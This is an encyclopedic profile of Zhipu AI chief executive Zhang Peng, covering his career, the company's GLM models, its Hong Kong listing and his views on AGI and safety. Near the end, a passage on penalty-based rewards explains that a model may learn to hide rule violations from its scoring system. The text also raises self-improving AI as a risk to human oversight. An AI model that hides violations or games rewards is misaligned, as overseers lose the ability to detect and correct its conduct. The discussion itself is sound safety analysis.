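# Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI: career, role at the Hong Kong listing, and public views on AGI and safety

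## From Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group to chief executive

Zhang Peng (张鹏) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops the GLM (General Language Model) family of large language models. He co-founded it in June 2019 with colleagues from the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department. Chinese speakers and most journalists call the company Zhipu, investors know it by its legal English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, and customers abroad know it by the brand Z.ai. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Another Zhang Peng, whose name is written with the same characters, founded the technology outlet GeekPark and often interviews AI executives, so it is easy to attribute one man's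 words to the other.

Zhipu's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. In an interview with Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment site Xueqiu, Zhang said that AI at the average human level across a range of abilities would count as AGI. The interview appears in English in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Zhang's co-founder Tang Jie sets a much higher standard. In a July 2026 staff letter, reproduced in 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), Tang defines AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, able to create original knowledge on the level of relativity theory. Such a system would be more capable than any single person, and many people would already call it artificial superintelligence (ASI), a term for AI that exceeds human ability in some tasks or in nearly all of them, depending on the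 speaker.

### Student and engineer at Tsinghua

Zhang entered Tsinghua in 1998, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026). He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology there in July 2002 and a master's in July 2005, and began working for the university the next month. He joined KEG at that point, according to Caixin Global's AI-written summary of its 2026 profile of Zhipu's founders. He stayed on Tsinghua's staff until December 2020, a year and a half after Zhipu began.

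Sources disagree on when Zhang received his doctorate. Tech Buzz China gives 2018 and connects the degree with Tsinghua's Innovation Leader Project. Zhipu's share-offering prospectus of 30 December 2025 gives June 2025 and lists the field as electronics and information. The prospectus is the better authority because the company's directors are responsible for its contents. The 2018 date may be the year Zhang enrolled, since Tech Buzz China also lists his bachelor's degree under 1998, the year he arrived as a student. If the prospectus is right, he finished the doctorate while chief executive, about seven months before the listing.

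In those years KEG specialised in turning text into structured data. It favoured knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities, such as who wrote a paper and which other papers it cites. A search engine can use such a database to answer a question about a person or a field, whereas a keyword index can only return documents that contain the right words. KEG's best-known system, AMiner, applied the idea to science as a search platform for researchers and their publications. Tang writes in the 2026 letter that it began in 2006 on a single desktop computer, with the aim of tracing how scientific disciplines evolve. Tang says it took ten years to reach about ten million users, and Caixin Global puts the total since 2006 at more than 30 million. The investor-relations address in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026)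 still ends in "aminer.cn".

Zhang's own part in this work is less clear. Caixin Global links AMiner to Tang but reports only that Zhang joined the group. In November 2009 he received the Wang Xuan News Science and Technology Award from an association of press technologists, which suggests that some of his work dealt with news text. News mining was one of KEG's subjects. In March 2024 Zhang, KEG professor Li Juanzi and Liu Debing, a senior engineer at Tsinghua who is now Zhipu's chairman, each received a first prize from the China Institute of Electronics. Li and Liu also hold a second prize in the 2021 national science and technology awards, but Zhang's official biography does not list that prize.

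Accounts also differ on who taught Zhang. Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026) names both Zhang and Tang as students of Li, and credits Li with founding KEG in 2001. *Zhipu AI*, a web history of the company, describes Zhang as Tang's doctoral student. Neither is a strong source. The first gets a character of Li's name wrong, and the second names Tang as chairman, while the company's filings name Liu. Tang earned a doctorate at KEG in 2006, a year after Zhang's master's degree, so Tang is very unlikely to have supervised the master's. Li, a lecturer at Tsinghua since December 2001, could have done so. Tang could have supervised Zhang's later doctorate, in which case each account would be right about a different degree. Zhang's biography in the prospectus names no supervisor.

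### The founding of Zhipu

Zhipu was legally established on 11 June 2019 with registered capital of 10 million yuan. Zhang, however, told the Global Times in *科技观察:智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* that the company emerged from Tsinghua in 2018, took up large-model research in 2019 and trained its first model in 2020. The 2018 date may refer to preparations before the registration.

News reports name different subsets of Zhipu's founders. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) calls Tang the "founder" and Liu the chairman. Caproasia and DIGITIMES credit Tang and Li as founders and describe Zhang only as chief executive, while Caixin Global names Tang, Zhang and Liu. The company's own prospectus lists a founding team of Liu, Li, Tang, a Dr. Xu, Zhang and Wang Shaolan, and gives Zhang the title of co-founder.

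The first share register helps explain why Tang so often appears alone. Tang held about 22% of the new company directly, Li 4%, Liu and Xu 0.8% each, and Zhang, though a founder, 0.4%. The largest block, about 49%, belonged to a partnership that Liu controlled.

It is unclear whether Zhang was chief executive from the start. Tech Buzz China dates his time in the post from 2019, but the prospectus dates his appointment to senior management to 1 January 2024, and Wang's to July 2019. The gap could reflect a formal reappointment or loose use of the title in the early years.

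Zhang told Fang that after 2019 the company concentrated on academic applications and tried out some services. Around 2020 or 2021 it began to look at how large models could earn money, and settled on what it calls model-as-a-service, in which customers pay to use a model and build it into their own products. An outside team tested the idea with a wider range of clients, and Zhipu then brought that team in-house. According to Caixin Global, Zhang is the founder responsible for commercialisation, while Tang is responsible for technology and Liu for capital.

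### Large models after GPT-3

KEG started moving from knowledge graphs towards language models before the company was founded. *Zhipu AI* dates the shift to 2018, after Google released BERT, a model that learns by guessing words blanked out of a text. *Zhipu AI* also describes a hybrid phase in which the group used its graphs to label training data for its models.

The larger change followed OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. As Zhang explained it to Fang, software for dialogue and question answering had until then worked as a pipeline, in which one component found the structure of a sentence, another picked out nouns and verbs, and later stages tried to work out the meaning. The results never satisfied the researchers. GPT-3 took in the whole sentence and answered without those steps, and in many cases it easily beat the pipeline. Zhang says he and his colleagues concluded that the paradigm might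 be changing. He told Liu and Hu that few people in China agreed. The common advice was to train small models, since 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would be enough for a specific task, and people asked why anyone needed a general model a hundred or a thousand times that size.

Zhipu then joined WuDao 2.0, a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence project that produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Caixin Global reports that the cost and length of such training runs pushed the company back towards smaller models of its own. The first, GLM-10B, had ten billion parameters. Its design combined the methods of GPT, which learns by predicting the next word from left to right, and BERT, which learns by filling gaps. GLM learns by restoring whole blanked-out stretches of text one word at a time.

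Zhang is a good witness to why the company changed course, but there is little evidence that the decision was his own. He says "we" throughout, and Caixin Global says "Zhipu". Tech Buzz China goes further, stating that Zhang "led GLM development". In *GLM*, a set of lecture slides on KEG's website, Tang traces the architecture to a 2021 paper by Du and colleagues.

### GLM-130B

In late 2021 the company reversed its position on model size. According to Caixin Global, it did so because models with more than 100 billion parameters were better at generalisation, the ability to cope with tasks outside the training data. To afford the hardware, Zhipu bought used graphics chips from game developers. GLM-130B, with 130 billion parameters, appeared in August 2022 according to Caixin Global and Tang's slides, or in September according to the company's own milestones. TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu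 AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) describes it as a bilingual Chinese and English model that Zhipu co-developed.

The company released the model openly so that outsiders could download and study it. Zhang told Liu and Hu that Apple and OpenAI were among those who did so to compare it with other systems. A conversational version, ChatGLM, followed in March 2023, along with ChatGLM-6B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

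In a 2026 letter, Tang describes this as the company's great early gamble, writing that "we" pulled resources from elsewhere and staked them on 100 billion parameters when most people thought the plan was mad. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, three or four months after GLM-130B and only about a year after the late-2021 decision, so the letter overstates the lead when it places GLM-130B a full year and a half before ChatGPT. The bet was still early by Chinese standards. Tang gives the fullest account of it from inside the company, while Zhang's remarks to Liu and Hu concern the release and its reception.

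### The bet on coding

Zhipu's third turn was a greater focus on existing work, since it had a programming model, CodeGeeX, as early as September 2022. 36Kr reports that at the start of 2025 the company began moving resources from other work into its models' ability to write code. Tang said at a public event that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that January, had more or less finished the exploration of chat as a paradigm, so Zhipu "bet" on coding and reasoning, the skills an AI agent needs to carry out a task. Caixin Global reports that the company chose tools that do things over tools that converse after internal discussions, but does not report who argued for what.

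Zhang's public case for it instead emphasizes generality. When Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025, he told Liu and Hu that existing models were not yet truly general, because one was good at programming and another at mathematics, but none was best at everything. He expected the next paradigm to be a single model that did well in every subject, like a straight-A student. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 according to that plan, first on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of general text, then on 8 trillion more in areas such as code, reasoning and agent tasks, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Zhipu ranked the model's average score over twelve benchmarks third in the world. Zhang defended the attention to coding on the same ground, telling Fang that it is a general capability with enormous commercial value.

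The commercial part of that judgement has held up well. By March 2026, Zhipu's annualised API revenue had reached 1.7 billion yuan, sixty times what it was a year earlier. In late June, GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Caixin Global, which reports both figures, also reports that Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter, so customers had been willing to pay more than it was charging.

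In his July 2026 letter on what comes after coding, Tang committed the company to two years of heavy investment in tasks that last weeks or months, agents that run without supervision, and models that train themselves. He put that research ahead of short-term revenue. He signed the letter as "founder of Zhipu", although he was not on the board that took the company public.

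## Zhang's role in the Hong Kong listing documents

### Posts and dates

Zhang sat on that board as an executive director, a board member who also works in the company's management. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a page of company data from S&P Global, lists him as co-founder, chief executive and general manager, and gives his age as 45 in May 2026. Under Chinese company law, the board appoints the general manager, who runs the business and answers to the board. Zhang therefore runs daily operations, but the directors can remove him.

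Zhang became a director on 26 March 2025. On the same day, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Zhipu changed from a limited liability company into a joint stock company, the legal form it needed to sell shares to the public. Four other directors have served about as long as Zhang, so his appointment looks like part of setting up a new board rather than a promotion. Simply Wall St and Tech Buzz China both date his time as chief executive from 2019.

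### The board

Nine directors took the company public. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026) lists the same nine in March:

- **Executive directors:** Liu Debing (chairman), Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan, who is also the employees' representative.
- **Non-executive directors:** Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng.
- **Independent non-executive directors:** Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Tang Ying.

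Executives hold three of the nine board seats, and founders (Liu, Zhang and Li Juanzi) also hold three. Neither group can win a vote without support from other directors. Liu signs the company's stock exchange announcements on the board's behalf. Li Juanzi sits with Xie and Yang on the audit committee, which reviews the accounts that Zhang's management team produces. Tang Jie, the chief scientist, is not on the board and is not the same person as Tang Ying.

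The table sets out the founders' positions, using figures from Simply Wall St for spring 2026. The stakes are direct holdings only.

| Founder | Post | Board seat | Direct stake | Pay for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Chairman | Executive | 0.21% | RMB157.1 million |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive and general manager | Executive | 0.09% | RMB68.4 million |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist | None | 6.02% | No figure |
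| Li Juanzi | Director | Non-executive | 0.76% | No figure |
| Wang Shaolan | Deputy general manager | None | No figure | RMB3.3 million |

### Who controls the votes

Zhang's own shares give him almost no voting power. His influence as a shareholder comes from a concert party agreement, a contract under which several shareholders act together. The parties are five of the founders (Liu, Tang, Li Juanzi, Dr. Xu and Zhang) and three entities (Beijing Lianpai, Huihui and Zhideng). Wang Shaolan, the remaining founder, is not a party. Zhipu's listing documents describe the parties as the controlling shareholders, with a combined holding of about 33.03% shortly before the offering.

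The offering diluted that holding. Zhipu had about 403 million shares beforehand and issued another 43 million, including an extra allotment that the underwriters took up in February. If the group neither bought nor sold, its stake fell to about 30.2% on the day of the listing and 29.8% in February. Hong Kong's listing rules generally treat a group with at least 30% of the votes as controlling, so the founders may now be slightly below that threshold. They can still block major changes, such as amendments to the articles of association, which need two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting, unless about 90% or more of all shares vote.

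Zhang's direct stake carries about 0.3% of the group's votes. Tang's is nearly seventy times as large, but still only about a fifth of the group's total, because the three entities hold most of the group's shares. Liu leads the group with a direct stake of only 0.21%, which may be explained by Liu's control, at the founding, of the partnership that owned 49% of the company. Zhang could also have an economic interest in some of the entities' shares, which a figure for direct holdings would not include.

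Zhipu raised more than RMB8.36 billion from many outside investors in eight rounds before the listing. An English text of the prospectus hosted by the GitHub account saranormous lists the delivery company Meituan's stake as 4.27%, less than Tang holds alone.

### Pay

Zhang's pay rose from about RMB3 million in 2024 to RMB68.43 million in 2025. Salary made up 3.4% of the 2025 figure, or roughly RMB2.3 million. Simply Wall St lists the other RMB66 million as bonuses, including company shares and options, but doesn't separate shares from cash.

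Most of Zhang's RMB66 million pay in 2025 was probably in shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that its share-based pay expense rose from RMB23.6 million in 2024 to RMB558.3 million in 2025, the year it prepared to list. Wang Shaolan, Zhang's deputy, received about as much in 2025 as Zhang had in 2024, so there is no sign of a general jump in executives' cash pay. If the award was in shares, the RMB66 million is an accounting estimate of its cost to the company, and Zhang's eventual gain will depend on the terms of the award and the share price.

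Liu's pay package was 2.3 times as large as Zhang's. A chairman doesn't usually earn that much more than the chief executive, but the gap makes sense if Liu works full time on the company's finances.

### The founders' division of labour

Zhang's formal title is much broader than the commercial role that Caixin Global describes, since a general manager is responsible for the whole business, including research. Both accounts can be accurate if Zhang is formally responsible for research but leaves decisions about it to Tang. In that case, Tang would have more influence than the lack of a board seat suggests.

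If commercialisation is Zhang's main job, revenue is the obvious way to judge his work. At the time of the listing, Zhipu earned most of its revenue from on-premise deployment (installing models on customers' own computers), which accounted for 84.8% of the total in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows that 86.5% of revenue now came from its open platform and API, through which customers pay to use models over the internet. Platform and API sales rose from RMB29.1 million to RMB825.2 million in a year.

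This growth reduced Zhipu's gross profit from 50% of revenue to 26% over the same period, because serving models online is less profitable for the company than installing them. It is hard to tell how much of the growth is due to Zhang. Zhipu's explanation is that sales jumped each time its models became able to do new kinds of work, which would give much of the credit to the researchers. Zhang's contribution would be the pricing, the subscriptions and the decision to cut back on-premise licensing, but the results do not name who was responsible for any of these.

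### The share offering

Zhipu listed under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules, a route for specialist technology companies that cannot meet the exchange's ordinary tests of profit, revenue and cash flow. In 2024 it had revenue of RMB312.4 million, lost RMB2.96 billion, and spent RMB2.2 billion on research and development, seven times its revenue. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked it second among Chinese developers of general-purpose large models, with 6.6% of the market by revenue. Companies that use Chapter 18C must tell investors about the risks, and Zhipu's prospectus warns of volatile prices and "inflated valuation" because such businesses are hard to value.

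The company offered 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each. According to the text hosted by saranormous, it set aside 5% of them for the Hong Kong public and 95% for international investors, and excluded US investors altogether. Mo and Chen, in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, a Reuters report, put the proceeds at HK$4.35 billion. The extra allotment in February brought the total to HK$5.0 billion. Zhipu planned to spend the net proceeds as follows:

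- 70% on research and development of general-purpose models;
- 10% on its model-as-a-service platform;
- 10% on business partners and strategic investments;
- 10% on working capital and general purposes.

Tang's side of the company was therefore due to receive most of the money, while the platform Zhang has to sell would get a much smaller share.

The listing also strengthened Zhipu's balance sheet. Earlier investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares, so accountants treated their investment as debt. At the end of 2025 this debt was RMB10.1 billion, and the company's liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB8.1 billion. Those rights ended with the listing, and the debt became ordinary equity.

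The company published its full-year results for 2025 in March. Revenue more than doubled to RMB724.3 million, while the loss grew to RMB4.72 billion. About RMB1.5 billion of that loss came from share-based pay and changes in the recorded value of the investors' buy-back rights. Without those items and the listing costs, the loss was RMB3.18 billion, more than four times revenue.

### The company's stated purpose

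The listing documents say that the founders started Zhipu to pursue AGI in China. They also list AGI development among the main risks to investors, because it is at an early stage and may not succeed. Neither statement gives a date for achieving AGI.

The company's definition of AGI has since changed. In the March results, Knowledge Atlas Technology defined it as AI that "matches and even surpasses human capabilities across all cognitive tasks", a higher standard than the average human level that Zhang described to Fang Sanwen. The interim results in August went further and adopted the definition from Tang's July staff letter, including the comparison with relativity theory. Tang's view thus became the company's official one within weeks. The board that issued the interim results includes Zhang but not Tang.

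Both sets of results also include a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. The first term has no agreed unit, so the formula cannot produce a valuation. It is better read as a summary of the business plan, which is to build more capable models and then sell more usage.

### Changes since the listing

Zhipu's market value reached HK$1 trillion on 22 June 2026, according to Caixin Global. At that price, Zhang's small direct stake would have been worth about HK$900 million. In July the company sold another 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, almost fourteen times the January offer price. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion after costs, more than six times what the listing had raised. It would also have reduced the founders' joint holding to between 28% and 29%, if nothing else had changed. Knowledge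 Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) announced plans to sell shares in Shanghai as well, which may dilute the founders' holding further.

*Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026) records that the company's legal English name also changed on the Hong Kong register on 8 July, from Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited to Z.AI Co., Ltd. Its Chinese name and its stock code, 2513, stayed the same.

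The board has lost one of its original nine members. FinancialReports' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, an index of company filings, lists the resignation of an independent director on 6 May. This was probably Tang Ying. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 15 June, still lists Tang as a director, but Xu Wenming had taken Tang's place by 14 July. Zhang was still an executive director on 31 August, when the board published the interim results.

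## What Zhang has said about AGI and when it will come

Zhang has consistently said that Zhipu should pursue AGI, but he has described AGI in several different ways and has avoided giving a date for it since 2024. Reports of his remarks often don't distinguish between what he means by the term, when he expects AGI, and whether he thinks it should be pursued.

### Early statements

Zhang's boldest remarks on timing come from the newsletter Turing Post (2024), which profiled Zhipu that May. It quoted him as saying "2024 will be the first year of AGI" and reported that he was sure Zhipu would match OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of the year and come very close to AGI.

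Turing Post gives no date or occasion for the quotation. The Chinese phrase was probably 元年, the opening year of an era, so Zhang probably meant that the push towards AGI would begin in 2024. Zhipu described the year similarly on slides for an open day that January, which divided the company's history into stages and labelled the one from 2024 onwards "aiming at AGI". The claim about coming very close by December is harder to defend, because Zhang himself said in July 2025 that no existing model was truly general.

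In another interview that Turing Post quotes, Zhang said the company's slogan was "Let machines think like humans" and that this was AGI. He also described reaching intelligence "beyond human level" as part of the same effort, so at this stage he did not clearly distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

The profile also includes a saying Zhang attributed to his colleagues, that however much money Zhipu raised or earned, it would be "a hindrance on our road to AGI". This may be a mistranslation, since Zhipu went on to raise as much money as it could, and the saying would make more sense if it described the money as the fare for the journey.

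### The Global Times interview, July 2025

Zhang spoke to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, on the day Zhipu released GLM-4.5 for anyone to download. When asked why the company had chosen that moment, he said an open release could lead researchers and companies to rethink the prospects for AGI, and perhaps to find the next computing paradigm.

Asked about the American government's new AI Action Plan, Zhang said that AI development was still essentially a search for the upper limit of AGI, and that nobody could know the cost in advance. He said China risked falling behind if it did not try, but that trying was expensive. He wanted a national strategy that would involve universities, research institutes and companies.

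Zhang argues here for pursuing AGI but makes no forecast. His argument relies more on competition with the United States than on any benefit AGI would bring, which suited both the question and the newspaper.

### The 2030 statement, September 2025

Two months later Zhang talked to reporters at the release of GLM-4.6. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) opened by reporting that superintelligence may be available by 2030 but will probably surpass people only in some respects. Zhang's own words were more guarded. He said that the concept was too vague to tie to a date and that people reach different conclusions about it. He then suggested that the 2030 forecasts might mean AI would be ahead of people in one or several aspects, while "likely still falling far short in many areas".

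One of these forecasts came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said the week before that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had speculated in 2024 that it could exist by 2035. Reuters does not give either man's definition. If superintelligence means AI that is better than people at nearly everything, Zhang disagreed with Altman but could still agree with Son, whose date is five years later. If it means AI that is better than people at some things, it has existed since at least 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion.

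That example also shows why Zhang's statement is hard to disprove. The first half was already true when he made it. The second half would be false if AI matched people in all but a few areas by 2030, but Zhang did not name the areas or define "far short". Anyone defending the statement in 2030 could probably find enough areas where AI was still weak to support it.

Remarks from 2026 fit the pattern Zhang described, though one is his own. He told Fang Sanwen that AI may already know more than the average person. Original science was harder for AI. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, a Chinese commentary from July 2026, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that an AI given everything known in Einstein's day obviously could not yet work out general relativity by itself. Hassabis said that something was missing.

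Failing this test may not mean that a model falls "far short", since hardly any person could work out general relativity either. A model could fail it and still do most jobs better than an average person.

### A marathon

Some time before the January 2026 listing, Zhang told a popular Chinese podcast that he had never believed AGI would be easy or quick. "It is a marathon," he said, and "you have to persist" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in TIME's *Zhang Peng*). This is much less optimistic than the view Turing Post reported in 2024.

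The podcast's host also asked Zhang to choose between running a company that achieves AGI and one that simply makes a lot of profit. Zhang, whose company was not profitable at the time, said he "wouldn't even have to think about it" and chose AGI.

### The Xueqiu interview, 2026

Zhang gave his fullest account of what AGI is in an interview with Fang Sanwen for an audience of investors. Fang asked whether people could reach AGI or only approach it. Zhang said that the term had no authoritative definition, but that with a sensible one AGI could very probably be achieved. In the Geopolitechs transcript, he said the real question was how long it would take.

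Zhang's method for defining AGI comes from Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. Developers first decide what behaviour would count as AGI, then work backwards to the abilities a model needs. Zhang presented the average-human standard as "one view" of this kind. He said that Zhipu had its own definition but did not spell it out.

Later in the interview, he described five levels of progress toward AGI that the company had once laid out. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan (张帆), had presented a different set of five at a conference in December 2024, according to 量子位 (QbitAI, 2024).

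| Level | Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Zhang Peng, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Learning and compressing knowledge |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Reasoning |
| 3 | Using tools | Self-learning |
| 4 | Self-learning | Rudimentary consciousness |
| 5 | Surpassing humans | Full consciousness |

Zhang Peng put current models about halfway through the third level of his scale, but did not say at which level AGI begins. The top of the scale is consciousness, which is harder to test for than average human ability. A developer can test whether a model does a job as well as most people, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious, and judging by behaviour alone, as Turing proposed, would not show whether it is. If AGI requires consciousness, it could be impossible to confirm, even if models are close to matching the average person.

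When Fang asked whether computing power, data or algorithms was holding AI back, Zhang said that the answer keeps changing. This helps explain why he avoids dates for AGI, because if he is right, a forecast based on today's bottleneck won't account for the next one. Researchers first thought that better algorithms would lead straight to AGI. As models grew, they worried that the internet did not hold enough text to train them, and once that problem looked manageable, they worried about chips. Now some blame the algorithms again, because training is inefficient, models lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, may need replacing.

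Zhang also had earlier predictions in mind. Optimists were already promising general AI within 20 years before the Lighthill Report of 1973, a British review that led to cuts in AI funding.

Zhang was less single-minded about how to pursue AGI than on the podcast. He said that American companies concentrate money on reaching the frontier, whereas Chinese ones "keep laying eggs along the way", turning each stage of progress into something useful. By this account, Zhipu can pursue AGI and earn revenue at the same time by selling what it has built so far.

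### The Changsha speech, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Zhang spoke about large models trained on Chinese-made chips at a forum on the culture and technology industries in Changsha, Hunan province. He said that models were moving faster from memorising knowledge towards general intelligence (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026, *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*). He then named four remaining tasks on the way to AGI, the last of which was safety governance.

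The first is long tasks, which Zhang described as open-ended jobs that involve more collaborators, take more time and may have no standard answer. His example was software development, which he said "we" must quantify and define so that models can do more of it. The definition matters because a model that learns by trial and reward needs a score to learn from. Tests can provide that score for a program, but there is no equally simple test for a good business plan.

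The second task is to build autonomous agent systems. Zhang wants to move from chatbots that answer questions to "digital employees" that divide up work as people do. One agent might draw up a plan while others look things up, write code and test it. On a large enough job, some agents would only allocate computing power and check the others' results.

The third, full self-training, means using computing power as "fuel for evolution" so that AI keeps improving itself. Zhang did not explain in Changsha how this would work, but Tang had done so four months earlier.

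### Tang's letter and the company's strategy

Tang's staff letter of 11 July in 36Kr lists the same four tasks in the same order. It also contains the phrases "digital employees" and "fuel for evolution". Tang calls the programme "Touch High" (摸高), and gives far more detail than Zhang did:

- **Long tasks:** Zhipu will develop a new kind of memory so that a model can learn and keep notes throughout a project. Given a goal such as designing a new cancer drug, it should be able to break the work into thousands of steps.
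- **Agent systems:** Thousands of agents with different skills and "personalities" will debate, review each other's code and allocate resources. Tang expects this to lead to fully automated companies.
- **Self-training:** High-quality human text is running out, so models will produce their own training data and learn by competing against each other, a method called self-play. They will also rewrite their own code inside a sealed test environment.

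Tang gave another example of a long task in May, according to 字母榜. A hacker looking for a flaw in software has to read the code, set up a test environment, try different attacks, discard false alarms and confirm the result. A model does not need to be more talented than the best hackers to compete with them, because thousands of copies can work day and night.

The Changsha list is therefore company strategy, which Tang set out first and Zhang presented as chief executive. Zhipu has also committed money to it. 字母榜 links the letter to the share sale two days earlier, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027.

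Tang and Zhang share some ideas, and it is hard to say who had them first. Tang's letter centers on raising the "upper bound" of intelligence, but Zhang had talked about exploring the upper limit of intelligence a year earlier, in the Global Times interview. Both also treat consciousness as a final stage. Tang expects AI to learn what "I" means once it has mastered the first three tasks, and Zhang told Fang that machines still lack a sense of "I am me."

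Zhang himself contributed less in Changsha. He gave the software example, which fits his role in charge of selling a coding model. He also advised defining a task before asking a model to do it, and he had told Fang to approach AGI the same way.

The two men differ more on how hard the remaining problems are. Tang writes that memory, continual learning and self-evaluation once seemed to require a new paradigm but are gradually being solved. Models can take in longer texts, companies release new versions more often, and the best models are beginning to evaluate their own output. Zhang told Fang that forgetting remains unsolved and that the Transformer itself is in doubt, though he was partly describing other people's worries. Tang also tells staff not to chase short-term revenue for two years, while Zhang's eggs along the way are revenue of that kind.

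Tang does not say when AGI will arrive either. The letter comes closest to giving a date when it cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, for a scenario in which the number of AGI systems running worldwide grows tenfold each year and reaches 100 million in five years. Together they would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single one surpassed a person. The five years are counted from when AGI first exists.

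By November, Tang was also more explicit than Zhang about the third task. A week before the Changsha speech, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considered recursive self-improvement (AI that improves the process of building AI) a critical route to AGI and a new risk to human oversight.

### Reasons to talk about AGI

Some Chinese commentators suspected that Tang's letter, which appeared just as the first shareholders became free to sell, was meant for investors as much as for staff. AI商业评论's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026) argues that the letter gave the market a new way to value Zhipu, based on its chance of leading the AGI era instead of this year's profit. National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) notes that a day before the letter, the founder of MiniMax, a rival whose shares were also coming out of lock-up, had promised to take no pay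 until the company achieved AGI. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares held up on the first trading day after the letter while Chinese chip stocks fell, though one day's trading cannot show that the letter was the reason.

The same suspicion applies to Zhang. His company loses several times its revenue and has sold shares three times in 2026, and investors who believe in AGI will put up with losses for longer. But Zhang was talking about AGI in 2024, well before the offering. In September 2025, when Zhipu was already preparing to list, he was more cautious about 2030 than Altman, which suggests he wasn't only trying to excite investors.

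Zhang risks little by being cautious, however, because a forecast without a date can't embarrass him later. Zhipu's spending is better evidence of its leaders' intentions. Before the listing, the company spent far more on research than it earned, and it set aside most of the listing's proceeds for more research. Zhang therefore probably means what he says about pursuing AGI. The spending is much weaker evidence of how soon he expects to get there, because Zhipu would need most of the same research just to keep up with its rivals in coding.

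## Zhang on risk, and Zhipu's Seoul safety commitments

### The safety task in Changsha

Safety governance was the last of the four tasks Zhang listed in Changsha. 王 and colleagues report that he proposed that developers advance superintelligence and superalignment together, and write ethics, laws and regulations into the model's "value function". Their report includes no example of either proposal.

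Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. It is harder than aligning today's models because developers still rely heavily on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Once a model writes code or proofs that those people cannot follow, they may reward work that only looks right.

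Zhang did not explain what "together" would involve. Zhipu might fund both kinds of research at once but remain free to release a stronger model whatever the safety researchers found. Or it might refuse to train the next model until it could show that the current one was under control, which could slow the company down.

The other proposal uses a term from reinforcement learning. A reward function scores what a model does, and a value function estimates how much reward the model can expect from a given position. Developers usually choose the rewards and let the value function follow, so Zhang was probably using the term loosely for whatever a model learns to pursue. The simplest way to add the law would be to subtract a penalty:

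reward = task score − λ × seriousness of the violation

Here λ sets the weight given to violations. A model trained this way still gains by breaking a rule whenever the extra task score is larger than the penalty. The penalty applies only to violations that the scoring system detects, so the model may learn to hide them. An absolute ban needs an additional mechanism, such as a separate filter that blocks the action. Zhang did not say whether the law would be a penalty or a ban, or which country's law would apply to a model used worldwide.

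Zhang titled his talk "From usable to trustworthy", but much of what he said about trust concerned hardware. He said Zhipu now trains and runs its models entirely on large clusters of Chinese-made chips. That protects the company from foreign suppliers, but a model trained on Chinese chips can be as unsafe as any other.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Zhang had taken a much stronger position thirteen months before the speech. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the statement and identifies the signatory as Z.ai's chief executive.

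This is hard to reconcile with advancing superintelligence and superalignment together. Scientists had not reached such an agreement by November 2026. In July, the Institute's reviewers found that no leading developer had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was building.

Zhang could consistently support a ban that applies to everyone while competing until governments impose one. That would fit his argument in 2025 that China risked falling behind if it did not try. He may also have had different things in mind on the two occasions. Weeks before signing, he had told reporters that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on, and a ban would need a clearer definition.

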